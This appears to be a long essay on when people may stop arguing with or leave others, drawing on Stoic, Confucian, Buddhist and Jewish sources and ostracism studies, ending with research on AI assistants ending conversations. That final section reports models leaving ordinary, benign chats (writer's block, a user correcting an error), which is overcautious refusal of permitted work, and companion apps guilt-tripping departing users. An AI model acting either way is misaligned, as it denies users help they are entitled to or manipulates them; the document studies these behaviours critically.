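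Epictetus does not say how much smoke is too much. Stephens argues that a situation that is only moderately bad, or that may well improve, would not justify leaving, and that Epictetus left the assessment to the individual. This is a serious weakness, because people in despair often cannot see that things may get better. Even a philosopher could misjudge it. Epictetus's own example of a very smoky place is Gyara, a barren island where emperors sent exiles. Nero had banished Epictetus's teacher, Musonius Rufus, there, and Musonius survived, returned to Rome and went on teaching.

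Epictetus mostly uses the open door to talk to people who are staying. In 1.24 he mentions children who stop playing when they no longer like a game, and tells his students that if they stay, they should not complain. He reasons that nobody is holding them there. If they remain, they must think it is worthwhile on balance, so they are wrong to see themselves as prisoners.

Confucian, Buddhist and Jewish rules say when a person may leave, but Epictetus also considers how the freedom to leave changes the position of someone who stays. The guest who could have gone home has chosen to hear the stories about Mysia as well as to eat the supper. If he sits there sighing, he makes the evening worse for everybody and is not really being patient. Someone who remembers that he can leave may find it easier to listen kindly, because he no longer feels trapped.

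But the argument applies only to people who can leave without intolerable consequences. A dinner guest or a Roman senator with a country estate could, but a slave or a child could not. Epictetus thought everyone had a way out only because he counted death as one. Without that assumption, many people have no way out and are entitled to complain.

Complaining is not always self-pity. A minister who remonstrates with his ruler is complaining, and he stays to do it. Epictetus's advice not to complain makes sense against grumbling that asks for nothing, but it would be harmful if it kept people from protesting or asking for help. It is the wrong advice for someone in distress, because other people can only help if they know something is wrong.

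### Abusive guests at the banquet

A short text among the surviving fragments of the early Stoics compares life to a party and lists five reasons why a party breaks up. Its modern editor attributed it to Chrysippus, the third head of the school, who died around 206 BCE, although one of his successors may have written it. In the version given in *The Stoics’ Five Reasons for Suicide*, the party ends if an urgent matter turns up, such as the arrival of a long-absent friend, if revellers burst in shouting obscenities, if the meat is spoiled, if the food runs out, or if the guests are too drunk to continue. Olympiodorus, a Platonist of the sixth century CE, has a similar passage in his commentary on Plato's *Phaedo*.

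The revellers are the closest Stoic writing comes to an abusive interlocutor who gives a person reason to leave. The text matches them with tyrants who force people "to do shameful deeds or say forbidden things". The tyrant matters because he can make people act wrongly, not because he insults them. Even here, then, abuse is a ground for leaving only if it threatens to compromise the person who stays, a worry similar to that of Mencius's charioteer.

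The same distinction appears in Epictetus's remark that he would rather be beheaded than shave off his beard, which marked him as a philosopher. Rist, a modern scholar of Stoicism, put this down to pride. Stephens disagrees, and thinks Epictetus was refusing to give up his chosen role to please a bully. Another man might think of his beard as just hair and shave it off without giving up anything he cared about, and Epictetus was not laying down a rule for everyone with a beard.

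The urgent matter corresponds to a sacrifice that would save a whole city, so the reason for leaving is to protect other people. The last three reasons stand for long illness, poverty and loss of one's reason. The comparison is weakest here, because friends, doctors and governments can often help with all three. The text doesn't mention that a host whose food ran out could send to the neighbours for more.

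The comparison also leaves out the most important difference between a party and a life, which is that a guest who leaves a party too early can come back or go to another one the following week. Mencius waited three nights near the border in case the king recalled him, and Udayi accepted a second invitation from the woman he had walked out on. Both could still discover that they had judged too soon. Nobody can do that after suicide, the exit the Stoics were discussing, so an argument that works for leaving dinner parties falls well short of justifying it.

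### Whether a post can be abandoned

Other philosophers held that people have no right to end their own lives. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates mentions a teaching that human beings are on a kind of guard duty and must not release themselves from it. Cicero also says in his *Dream of Scipio* that nobody may depart without the order of the god who gave him his soul. A sentry may not leave his post just because he finds it unpleasant, since other people rely on him to keep watch.

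Epictetus accepted much of this. In 1.9 he imagines his students, tired of feeding and washing their bodies, asking him for permission to go back to God, their kinsman. He would tell them to wait for God's signal and to stay until then where God has put them. Their time there is short, he says, and thieves, tyrants and courts cannot do much to people who think as they do. He reminds them that Socrates refused to stop philosophising when his judges offered to acquit him on that condition, because he would not desert the post God had given him.

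Epictetus also disapproved of people who preferred death to hardship. The senator Thrasea used to say that he would rather die today than go into exile tomorrow. Musonius criticised him for it, and Stephens notes that Epictetus agreed with Musonius.

Scholars disagree about who gives the signal to depart. Rist and Droge take Epictetus to mean that God must command the departure, so a person's own decision is never enough. Stephens replies that Epictetus was too aware of the limits of human knowledge to expect people to guess what God wanted. On Stephens's reading, the signal is the person's own sober judgement that he can no longer live as a human being should. The Stoics thought that human reason was part of the reason that governs the world, so they saw no conflict between obeying God and following a sound judgement.

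This reply keeps the image of the post but removes most of its force, because a sentry who decides for himself when he has been on duty long enough is not really under orders. An unsound judgement may also feel as much like a signal as a sound one. The Stoics had an answer for a perfectly wise man, who by definition does not make such mistakes, but they admitted that they could hardly point to such a man.

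Platonists had their own difficulty, because Plato told people to flee from this world, where evil belongs to mortal things. *De rationali e vita excessu*, a study of Plotinus and the Stoics, examines how far that might sound like an invitation to suicide. Plotinus, the leading Platonist of the third century CE, thought it was not one. He argued in a short essay that people should not end their lives while they can still make any progress, which in effect asks them to be as patient with themselves as Seneca was with Marcellinus.

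In *Discourses* 2.15, Epictetus says that a friend of his decided to die for no reason and insisted that people should stick to their decisions. Epictetus answered that they should stick only to sound ones. He told the man that his death would deprive the others of a friend, a companion and a fellow citizen, and would be like killing an innocent person. The friend was at least as stubborn as the Sceptic in 1.5, but Epictetus did not ask whether he could argue with this man any longer. He kept arguing, with great difficulty, until the man changed his mind.

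## Where the traditions disagree about leaving

Epictetus was more patient with a friend who had resolved to die than with a stubborn Sceptic, and few of the other traditions conflict with that. The traditions differ much more on whose interests justify leaving, how to tell that a listener is hopeless, who has to stay regardless, and whether leaving ever reforms the person left behind.

### For whose sake a person leaves

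In easy cases the five grounds all support leaving. If a ruler never listens, pays his advisers to approve of his crimes and makes their office ridiculous, a minister hardly needs to know which ground is his reason for leaving.

The brahmin lady who ordered Udayi to preach is a harder case because she was capable of learning. Udayi left out of respect for the teaching. Seneca, who chose pupils he expected to make progress, might well have taught her anyway.

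In Benedict's monastery, a stubborn offender's good can conflict with other people's good. If only his good counted, the abbot should presumably keep sending wise older brothers to talk to him and never expel him.

Protecting third parties can also be a reason to stay. When Shmuel let a guest move out because the host hit his own wife, she lost an outsider who might have restrained her husband.

The traditions disagree most sharply over whether people may leave for their own sake. Maimonides would send a man to the desert to keep him from picking up his neighbours' habits, and Xunzi's gentleman chooses his company just as carefully. The best argument for this view comes from Mencius, who says that someone who has bent himself cannot straighten anyone else. An adviser who goes along with a ruler's crimes to keep his place at court has lost the independence that made his advice useful, so staying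 doesn't help the ruler either.

Aquinas, however, treated withholding correction out of fear for oneself as a sin, and the Buddha called the trouble of correcting someone a trifle if the correction works. They had good reason to be strict, because almost anyone who finds a conversation unpleasant can convince themselves that it is corrupting them.

Facts cannot settle the whole disagreement, because it is partly about how much people owe one another. But each reason for leaving commits the person who gives it to certain behavior, and failing to follow through can show that the reason was a pretext. A teacher who leaves for the pupil's good has to make sure the pupil learns why, which Mencius apparently failed to do with Teng Geng. Someone who claims to have left for another person's good but never told that person anything was probably thinking of himself. Someone who leaves to protect others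 should warn them, and someone who leaves because he has run out of arguments should come back if he finds a better one.

### How anyone can know that a person is hopeless

The *Qu Li* has an adviser protest three times before leaving, Mencius's gentleman examines himself, and the Talmud's story of the marked foreheads suggests that nobody can know in advance that a protest will fail. A number fixed beforehand protects the listener from an adviser who would give up in a temper after one rude answer. Self-examination helps the adviser notice when the failure is his own fault, which counting protests does not. And if nobody can know that a protest will fail, an adviser can't use its expected failure as an easy excuse for keeping quiet.

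A calculation with illustrative numbers helps to show how they fit together. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a man can be moved at all, and that each attempt has a 0.4 chance of moving him if he can be. The chance that a movable man resists three attempts in a row is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. Before the adviser starts, the chance that the man is movable but will resist all three attempts is therefore 0.5 × 0.216 = 0.108, and the chance that he is immovable is 0.5. After three attempts have failed, only those two possibilities remain. The chance that he is movable is now 0.108 ÷ (0.108 + 0.5), or about 0.18, so the chance that a fourth attempt succeeds is about 0.18 × 0.4, or 7%.

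The first row of the table gives this case. The other two rows change the starting assumptions.

| Chance at the start that he is movable | Chance that one attempt moves a movable man | Chance that he is movable after three failures | Chance that a fourth attempt works | Chance that at least one of ten more attempts works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 7% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 4% | 27% |
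| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 6% | 41% |

If the starting chance that the man is not hopeless is 0.7 and the attempts are weak, he is probably not hopeless even after three failures. If the starting chance is 0.5 and the attempts are strong, he probably is hopeless by then. But a fourth attempt is slightly more likely to work in the second case, because the attempts are stronger. An adviser can therefore think the man is probably not hopeless without thinking he is worth another try, and vice versa.

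Whether a 7% chance of success justifies another attempt depends on the stakes. On these figures, trying again makes sense if the benefit of success would be more than about 14 times the burden of trying. At 4%, it would have to be more than about 24 times. An argument with Wes about taxation would probably fail that test, but Epictetus's argument with his friend would pass it easily, even at far worse odds.

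The last column suggests why people in different positions should behave differently. When each attempt has little effect, three failures prove little and long patience works better. A son or fellow monk, who will be there for years, may be right to keep trying with a man whom a travelling preacher would be right to leave after one evening.

Self-examination matters here because the chance that each attempt succeeds depends on the adviser as well as the listener. Three good protests belong in the first row, but three clumsy or insulting ones belong in the second, where they leave the man's prospects only a little worse than before. A minister who counts his protests without asking whether they were any good does not know which row applies, and will probably overrate them.

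The calculation also partly supports the claim that nobody can know, since the chance that the man is movable is still about 0.6% after ten failed attempts of the stronger kind. But a person can reasonably stop without being certain. The righteous people in the Talmud's story were at fault because they had never protested at all.

The calculation simplifies by assuming that all attempts are alike, that they do no harm and that the man stays the same between them. The Buddha varied his methods with difficult pupils, and each new method needs a new estimate. Seneca thought that advice loses force with repetition, and Aquinas feared that it could make a sinner worse, so either of them would have stopped sooner than the table suggests. The man's circumstances may also improve. Mencius blamed bad harvests for young men's violence, so a good harvest might improve their behaviour more than a fourth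 speech would.

To settle how many attempts are enough, we would need records of what happened when people continued after the third. A rule that tells ministers to leave after three failures produces hardly any fourth attempts. Jews who followed Maimonides and kept rebuking until someone hit them would have had much better evidence, but nobody seems to have recorded it.

### Who may not leave

Confucians allow a minister to leave his ruler but require a son to stay with his parents. Aquinas lets a friend stop correcting a sinner, but he doesn't let a judge stop. Buddhists differ from both. The Buddha had to leave home to seek awakening, leaving behind the family tie that Confucians thought nobody could dissolve. He also left the quarrelling monks at Kosambi, although he was responsible for the whole community. Aquinas would probably have expected him to stay and impose a penalty.

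The case for requiring relatives and officials to stay is that they are hard to replace. A father cannot replace a son the way a ruler can replace a minister. People can also be franker with each other when nobody can break the tie between them, because neither has to worry that a quarrel will end it. For judges, other people's safety matters too, since a judge who gives up on a violent man because he does not listen leaves the man's neighbours in danger.

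The main objection is that the ban on leaving often binds the weaker party, and the stronger party knows it. Shun's parents tried to burn him and then to bury him, and he remained their son. A father who is sure that his son will never leave has little to fear from the son's protests. Confucians could answer that a son may disobey, and that Shun escaped from the burning roof. Apparently a son may flee danger as long as he doesn't renounce the family. This concession matters, but it leaves a son like Shun within reach of the parents who tried to kill him.

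The duty to stay could come from the role or from someone's dependence on the person in it, and it would help to decide which. Role and dependence usually go together, as they do for the parent of a small child. If the duty comes from dependence, a grown son could leave a cruel father who is healthy and well looked after, but an official could not resign during a flood. Zheng Xuan, who wrote simply that the closest kin do not part, would have rejected the first conclusion. Mencius came close to the second when he praised Zisi for staying in a threatened state.

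Dependence seems the better test because it places the duty on people who can do some good by staying. It also allows someone else to take over the duty, as when fathers teach one another's sons.

### How the freedom to leave affects protest

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman studied what people do when a firm, party or state they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. He thought the option to leave could either weaken or strengthen voice.

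Complaint weakens when leaving is easy, because few people will take the trouble to argue if they can go elsewhere. The people who care most about quality also tend to leave first, and they would have complained most effectively. Hirschman wondered why the Nigerian railways served customers badly even though lorries competed with them. He concluded that the customers most likely to make a fuss had switched to lorries, and that losing them mattered little to the railway because it could rely on public money. The *Classic of Filial Piety* supports a similar worry about ministers who resign.

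The option to leave strengthens a complaint when it works as a threat, because a manager has more reason to listen to a customer who might go. For the threat to work, the customer must be able to leave but reluctant enough to complain first. Hirschman called this reluctance loyalty, and thought it most useful when it delays departure without ruling it out.

By that standard, the *Qu Li* rule is well designed. It requires a minister to protest three times before leaving, so a ruler who knows the rule can take the third protest as a final warning. A son's protests carry no such threat. Mencius's good prince treated departing ministers generously, which made leaving easier and the threat to leave more believable. Princes who seized departing ministers' property discouraged others from making that threat.

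Hirschman was less sure about officials in a powerful state. He discussed members of President Johnson's government who disliked the Vietnam War but did not resign. Such people can always tell themselves that the policy would be worse without them, and the argument gets stronger as the policy gets more dangerous. Hirschman distrusted this reasoning but did not dismiss it. He suggested, with some irony, that it may be useful for a few sensible officials to be too spineless to resign, so that they are still in government when a disaster threatens. He also noticed that resigning does not free officials from the results of the state's policies, such as a lost war.

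His account suggests that when ministers leave matters more than how many leave. A minister who leaves early and silently deprives the court of a critic and gives the ruler no reason to reconsider. If he leaves after giving a warning that others know about, he may make the next minister's warning more effective, even if his own failed.

### What exclusion does to people

A ruler loses an adviser when a minister leaves, but a pupil or a monk who is left alone may lose most of the people he relies on. The Buddha, Benedict and Mencius all thought that being left alone could reform someone. The best argument for their view is that an offender cannot argue with people who refuse to talk to him. Channa, for example, had a retort for every monk who corrected him, until they stopped speaking to him. The argument against it is that someone nobody will talk to has lost the people who could tell him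 what to do differently.

Psychologists have run many experiments on ostracism, which they define as ignoring and excluding someone. The most common uses Cyberball, a computer game of catch. The participant believes the other two or three players are people, but the program controls them. In one condition, everyone gets an equal share of the throws. In the other, the participant gets the ball twice at the start and then never again, without explanation.

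*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest et al., 2015) combined 120 Cyberball studies covering 11,869 participants. On each study's first measure, excluded players did worse than included ones by an average of 1.36 standard deviations, a very large effect for a psychology experiment. On the last measure, taken on average just under five minutes after the game, the gap was about 0.76 standard deviations. The effect size varied a lot between studies, but neither age nor sex reliably predicted it.

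These figures mostly show that exclusion hurts. The studies usually measured mood and the sense of belonging, self-esteem, control and meaning. Only 14 first measured how participants treated other people, and those found weaker effects. The pain may also last longer than five minutes. In *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* (2024), excluded players still reported a worse effect several hours after leaving the laboratory, even though the experimenters had already told them that the exclusion was staged.

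In *Testing effects of social rejection on aggressive and prosocial behavior*, Quarmley, Feldman and colleagues (2022) ran three meta-analyses with 3,864 participants in all. Rejection increased aggression by 0.41 standard deviations across 19 studies, and reduced helpful or generous behaviour by 0.59 across seven. It also made people behave worse, by 0.71, in 15 studies that let them choose between kind and unkind behaviour, which suggests that rejected participants don't turn aggressive only because the experimenter offers them nothing else to do.

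*The Relationship Between Social Exclusion and Aggression* (Jin, Shao and Huang, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.38 between the two. This is weaker evidence that exclusion causes aggression, because the correlation could also arise if groups exclude people who are already aggressive.

Results like these weaken the case that silence will improve a person. Excluded people do sometimes try to win back favour, and *Outcasts and saboteurs* (2021) lists flattery, greater compliance and unconscious imitation among their responses. But people can flatter and comply without reforming, and Vaddha told his lie out of compliance.

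The anger also seems to be directed at the whole group that did the excluding. *Ostracism and sharing in an intergroup context* (Reem and Zeev-Wolf, 2023) reports an experiment in which excluded players shared less with the group that had rejected them, including members they had never dealt with, but were as generous to outsiders as anyone else. A teacher who excludes a pupil may therefore turn him against the whole school but leave him friendly towards its rivals. Something like this may have happened to the Buddhist pupils who joined other schools when their preceptors would not forgive them.

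Exclusion looks more useful in experiments where people have earned it and can return. In *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 2014), 216 people played a game in groups of four. In each round, every player received ten points and chose how many to put into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. A selfish player could keep all ten points and still get a share of what the others put in. Players changed groups after every round. In one version they could send a note about a former partner to that person's next group, and in another the next group could also vote to exclude someone for a round.

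Over six rounds, players gave an average of about 18 of their 60 points in the basic game, 30 when they could send notes, and 43 when they could also exclude people. In the version with exclusion, contributions were higher in the first round, before anyone had been left out, so the threat alone raised contributions. After sitting out a round, players contributed about as much as those who had not sat out.

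These players may only have worked out that selfishness no longer benefited them. That would count as success for a community that wanted a thief to stop stealing, but less so for a teacher who wanted a pupil to understand why stealing is wrong.

In that game, an excluded player moved on to people who had not voted against him. Solda and Villeval (2020), in *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, returned excluded players to the same group. Groups of four shared an account for 20 rounds, and each member could withdraw up to 20 units from it for private use. Two votes were enough to exclude a member. Exclusion lasted one round in some groups and three in others, and in the rest the members also voted on its length.

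When the experimenters fixed the length of an exclusion, people took less from the account after a long one than after a short one. When the group's members chose the length, long exclusions had less of an advantage. People excluded briefly by a group that could have excluded them for longer were more forgiving and retaliated less. They seem to have noticed the leniency. The Buddha's rule that monks should press some offenders less hard than others therefore looks sensible, provided the offenders can tell that they are being treated leniently.

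An excluded Cyberball player, by contrast, has done nothing wrong, gets no reason and has no way back into the game. In the two money games, the selfish players could work out why the others had excluded them, and they knew they would play again. This could explain why people improve their behaviour after exclusion in the money games but become aggressive after Cyberball, though the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

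### From a ball game to a teacher's silence

In everyday life, the people who ignore someone are usually people they know. For *Ostracism in Everyday Life* (2024), Büttner, Ren and colleagues asked 323 Americans to use their phones over 14 days to report whenever someone excluded or ignored them. Strangers accounted for only 9.5% of the 853 reports made on the spot, compared with 23% for close relatives, 20% for people from work and 16% for partners.

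The participants also rated what they felt like doing on a scale from 1 to 7. Wanting to be alone averaged 4.35, helping someone 2.76 and hurting someone 1.44. The more an incident threatened their sense of belonging, control and worth, the more they wanted to withdraw or hurt someone, and the less they wanted to help or talk. In a second study, Büttner and colleagues asked 272 people five times a day for a week what they had actually done. People who felt more threatened withdrew more often, but they did not behave badly towards others more often.

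Experiments can produce the same pattern when participants have the option to withdraw. In *Facial Temperature Responses to Ostracism in Women* (2025), 95 women could respond to exclusion by handing out coins kindly or unkindly in a hypothetical game, or by doing nothing. Forty-nine did nothing, 29 responded unkindly and 17 responded kindly. The debate over whether exclusion leads to repair or aggression therefore leaves out what may be the most common response, withdrawal. A teacher could easily mistake withdrawal for success, because a pupil who has withdrawn causes no more trouble.

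A teacher's silence could work better or worse than exclusion from a game of Cyberball. The pupil usually has a history with the teacher and wants something from him, so he has more reason to change than a student who will never see the other players again. He may also know what he did wrong. But he has more to lose, and judging by the phone studies, a more threatening exclusion makes people less inclined to approach anyone. A silence of several months may also have quite different effects from one of three minutes. The Cyberball participants were about 20 years old on average and almost all from Western countries, so they are a poor guide to how a monk would react.

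The safest conclusion to draw from Cyberball about monasteries and classrooms is that silence hurts even when little depends on it. Anyone who uses it on a pupil therefore needs a better reason than wanting quiet. The experiments with money give some support for telling the person why and letting him return soon, as the Buddhist community did with Vaddha, but none for expecting him to work out the reason for an unexplained silence himself.

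A fairer test would follow pupils whose teachers had stopped teaching them over a real fault. It would compare pupils whose teachers explained the fault and how to be taken back with pupils whose teachers said nothing, and it would check on both groups months later, including those who had left. Experimenters could hardly arrange this, since Hartgerink and colleagues consider it unethical to study prolonged ostracism in a laboratory. The evidence would have to come from schools and religious communities that already use silence as a penalty and are willing to keep records of the people who left because of it.

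## How AI assistants end conversations and what they do with the option

Experimenters can give an AI assistant a way to leave a conversation and repeat that conversation as often as they like, whereas they cannot ethically shut a pupil out for months. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to reply. Until recently, these programs had to answer every message, however vile, even if only to refuse.

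Microsoft's Bing Chat was an early exception in 2023. Microsoft instructed it to end conversations that became confrontational, and users complained that it did so too often, as Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) report in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*. They think Microsoft mainly wanted to avoid controversial replies.

### Anthropic's conversation-ending tool

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, a tool that closes a chat to further messages. At first it worked only in the company's consumer chat products. Anthropic lets the model use the tool when the user asks it to end the chat. The model may also use it when the user persists with abuse or harmful requests, several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, and there is no hope of a productive exchange. It should not end the chat if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or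 someone else.

Abuse alone is therefore not enough reason to end a conversation. The model must also judge that the user is hopeless, meaning that nothing it says will help. Mencius's gentleman makes the same judgment before he stops arguing with an abusive man.

The model's own instructions were a little stricter than the public announcement. According to Ensign and colleagues, the July 2025 instructions required the model to give an explicit warning before leaving. It could never leave when there was a possibility of self-harm, violence or a mental health crisis, whether or not the danger was imminent. If a user asked it to end the chat, they had to confirm that they understood this was permanent before it could do so.

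"Permanent" applies only to that one chat. The user can start a new one immediately and continue their other chats. They can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, which Anthropic allows so that people don't lose long conversations they care about. Users don't have to apologise or wait, as Vaddha did before the monks would accept his food again. An abusive user can therefore go back to just before their last insult and carry on, so the tool spares the model the rest of one exchange but doesn't keep the person away.

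Auren, a subscription app for personal growth that runs on Claude, lets its model block a user from all chats, either permanently or for a period the model sets. Ensign and colleagues report that permanent blocks have tended to follow only abuse or serious breaches of the app's terms.

The tool came out of Anthropic's work on model welfare, the study and protection of any interests AI models may have. Before releasing Opus 4, the company tested how it reacted to harmful tasks and found that it strongly preferred to avoid them, showed a pattern of "apparent distress" when real users kept asking for harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations that allowed it to. This happened mostly when users persisted after several refusals.

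These findings are weaker evidence of welfare than they may seem. Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests, so we would expect a model to avoid them whether or not it feels anything. The company's word "apparent" is consistent with this. The tests do show that the behaviour is consistent, which a developer needs to know before writing a rule about when the model may leave.

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, also encourages the model to set boundaries openly with users who are insulting, malicious or persistently abusive. A model can do that without ending the conversation, by telling the user that it will not continue in the same way.

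Mehta (2026), in *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse*, found no public record of a similar tool at OpenAI, Google or Meta as of May 2026. Some makers of companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, instead discourage people from leaving. Mehta cites an audit by De Freitas and colleagues of 1,200 farewells in popular companion apps, which found that the apps answered 37% of them with emotional manipulation, such as an appeal to guilt. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased people's activity in the app after saying goodbye by up to 14 times.

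### A ban on cruelty to models

In October 2026, Anthropic added a duty for users to the options it had given its models. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) introduced revised rules for everyone who uses its products, in force from 12 November. Most of the changes clarify older rules on matters such as weapons and surveillance, but under a new rule in the *Usage Policy*, users may not "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The rule comes last in a list that otherwise mostly protects people, for example from bullying and harassment.

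Anthropic says the ban covers only extreme cases, in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. It exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in creative writing, and testing or research on models. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, gives the examples of a programmer who swears at a bot that has just broken their software and a writer who wants a torture scene.

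"Sustained" is fairly easy to check by counting messages, but "needless" is harder because it depends on the user's purpose, which may not appear in the chat. A novelist may never mention the novel. A researcher testing how a model reacts to cruelty has good reason not to announce the test, because the model might then react differently. The people Anthropic exempts can therefore look exactly like the people it bans. The Buddhist rules on sunshades and sandals avoid this difficulty because they ignore the listener's motives.

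Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, cites a post from Claude's developer team saying that ending conversations will remain the primary means of enforcement. Sood notes that the new clause does not mention banning anyone, but elsewhere in the same policy Anthropic reserves the power to warn users, limit their access, suspend them or cut them off for any violation. A ban would be a much heavier penalty than a closed chat, because the policy forbids banned users from returning through another account.

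The ban also applies more widely than the option to end conversations. It covers anyone who sends messages to Claude, including through another company's software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* mentions the option to end extreme conversations only in Claude.ai, the chat service, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Someone who torments a Claude model inside a shop's customer service bot would be breaking the rule, but the model would have to keep answering unless the shop had built its own way to end conversations.

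### How often people insult chatbots

The day after the ban took effect, *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) reported that about a third of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted one. The figure appeared in several countries that month, often with little explanation of its origin. It comes from the company Searchable, which analysed anonymous messages that Americans sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian news site, reports that there were 8 million messages and that users had shared them voluntarily. People willing to share their chats may well be more polite than average, or may care less who reads them.

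The number is also easy to misread. Cawley (2026), in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, and NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* both report that a third of users have sworn at a chatbot, which would include people who did so only once in a year. 24 Kanal reports that a third of users do so regularly, but nothing in the other reports supports that. Anthropic's ban on sustained abuse would presumably apply to only a small fraction of the users who have sworn at a chatbot.

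The chatbot's own mistakes accounted for 52% of the hostile messages. It had failed to follow instructions, given wrong or invented answers, or misunderstood the request. Another 8% came after the chatbot had refused a request on safety grounds or lectured the user. Mencius's gentleman examines his own conduct first when someone mistreats him, and in at least half of these cases he would have found a fault.

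Searchable also found that chatbots resolved the user's problem in 24% of conversations with insults and 35% of those without. People tend to swear when a chatbot has already failed at something, so the conversations with insults probably contain more hard problems. That could explain the gap, which 24 Kanal treats as proof that rudeness makes the answers worse. A proper test would ask the same model the same question politely and rudely, many times.

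Men used 33% more derogatory language than women, according to NEWStalk 870, and people aged 35 to 44 swore more than those aged 18 to 24. People in Nevada, the rudest state, swore at twice the rate of people in New Jersey, the most polite.

### When models leave

Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends a conversation, as Goa points out, so the evidence comes from experiments. Ensign and colleagues published the first detailed study in August 2025. The team was not fully independent of Anthropic, since Fish, a co-author, works there and Ensign was in its fellowship programme, but they published their code and data.

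They offered models an exit in three ways:

- a tool that the model can call to end the conversation
- a fixed piece of text that the model can write to end it
- a question, inserted temporarily into the conversation, asking whether the model wants to leave

The third method costs more to run because the model has to answer an extra question. The order in which the question lists the two options can also affect the answer. But because the question lists the option to leave, the model doesn't have to keep track of it through a long conversation.

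For realistic material, the researchers used two large collections of conversations between people and earlier versions of ChatGPT. To keep costs down, they tested three freely available models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2b and GLM-4-32B, which are all much smaller than the models behind commercial assistants. Each model responded to every user message in turn, and the researchers counted the conversations in which it left at least once.

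The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. Ensign and colleagues think these figures overestimate the real rates. The earlier replies in each conversation came from a different model, and in a separate check, models sometimes left up to four times as often when they took over another model's conversation, which the researchers could not fully explain. The inserted question also produced false exits, which they estimate inflated that method's rates by 22%. After allowing for both problems, they put the real rates at between 0.06% and 7%.

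The top of the corrected range is still more than 100 times the bottom, so no single figure can describe how often language models leave. The method also affected which conversations they left. A model might leave one conversation when it had a tool and a quite different one when asked about leaving. Ensign and colleagues reply that human preferences are also inconsistent and can change with the wording of a question. That is fair, but if a model's choices depend on the method, they are weak evidence of which conversations it would prefer to avoid. Changing the wording within one method mostly changed how often models left, not the kinds of conversation they left, which is better evidence of a stable pattern.

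Leaving also differed from refusing. In up to 13% of the real conversations, depending on the model and method, a model left although it would not have refused the request. For two of the three methods this figure is an estimate, because a model that calls the tool often writes nothing else that would show whether it would have refused. The researchers measured how often the model refused without an exit and how often it left with one, then combined the two rates as if they were independent for any given message. They probably aren't quite independent, since a message that provokes a refusal may also be more likely to provoke an exit.

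To compare more models, including commercial ones, they wrote a test set of 1,630 single messages. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's, and 3.9% for freely available ones. These rates are very weak evidence about abuse, because almost 90% of the messages were harmful requests and the set included no abusive users, since a conversation usually takes several turns to become abusive.

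Ensign and colleagues examined 8,319 exits by the Qwen model, along with short journal entries in which the model gave its reasons. As expected, the model left conversations with users who were abusive or made harmful requests. More surprisingly, it also left conversations with users who wrote in capitals, discussed writer's block, brought up something disgusting or pretended to be the assistant. The researchers worry that a model that leaves whenever someone mentions a normal bodily function could make people ashamed of that function.

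In one kind of case, a user correctly pointed out the model's mistake, and the model recognised it but then ended the conversation. It wrote in its journal that it no longer trusted itself to give accurate information. Mencius's gentleman would have corrected the fault and stayed. The user had just shown that they could supply the right answer, so the conversation had improved.

The researchers acknowledge that journal entries of this kind may not describe what caused an exit. Exits are a practical problem whatever their cause, and the researchers suggest ways to make a mistaken one less harmful. A model could start with a short time-out and impose longer ones only for repeated or serious abuse, as Auren's does. It could also simply not reply to a message, and resume if the user calmed down or changed the subject. The second idea is close to the Qur'an's instruction to leave mockers until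 they talk about something else.

### Insults that did not end the chat

Mehta, an independent researcher, tested a newer commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in May 2026. The study used 24 scripts in which a user kept up some kind of pressure for five to eight messages, whatever the model replied. The model had no way to leave in 112 conversations, and in the other 96 it had a tool for ending the chat, with rules for its use that Mehta paraphrased from Anthropic's announcement.

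| What the user did | Conversations with the tool | Ended by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the model to end the chat | 12 | 12 |
| Persisted with harmful requests | 16 | 8 |
| Sent pointless messages in a loop | 8 | 2 |
| Was rude but wanted a task done | 12 | 2 |
| Insulted the model with growing intensity | 16 | 0 |
| Insisted that the model existed to serve them | 12 | 0 |
| Begged the model not to leave | 12 | 0 |
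| Was in distress | 8 | 0 |

Mehta had expected verbal abuse to trigger the tool most often, but it never did. In one conversation, the user asked for a haiku about autumn and insulted the model after each one. The model kept writing haiku without mentioning the abuse. When the user finally called it a garbage program and demanded an answer, it replied, "I'm here. What do you need?"

The model twice left people who were merely frustrated and never left anyone who was abusive, but these numbers are too small to show that it is more likely to leave frustrated people than abusive ones. If two exits had fallen at random among those 28 conversations, both would have landed in the frustrated group about 17% of the time. The absence of exits under abuse is a little more informative. If the model left 17% of abusive conversations, 16 attempts would still produce no exits about one time in 20, so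 the true rate for these scripts is probably below 17%.

The same caution applies to the most reassuring result, that the model stayed in all eight conversations with distressed users, as its instructions required. A model that left 31% of such conversations would still have a one-in-20 chance of staying in all eight. A developer would want hundreds of trials before relying on those instructions, because one exit at the wrong moment could do great harm.

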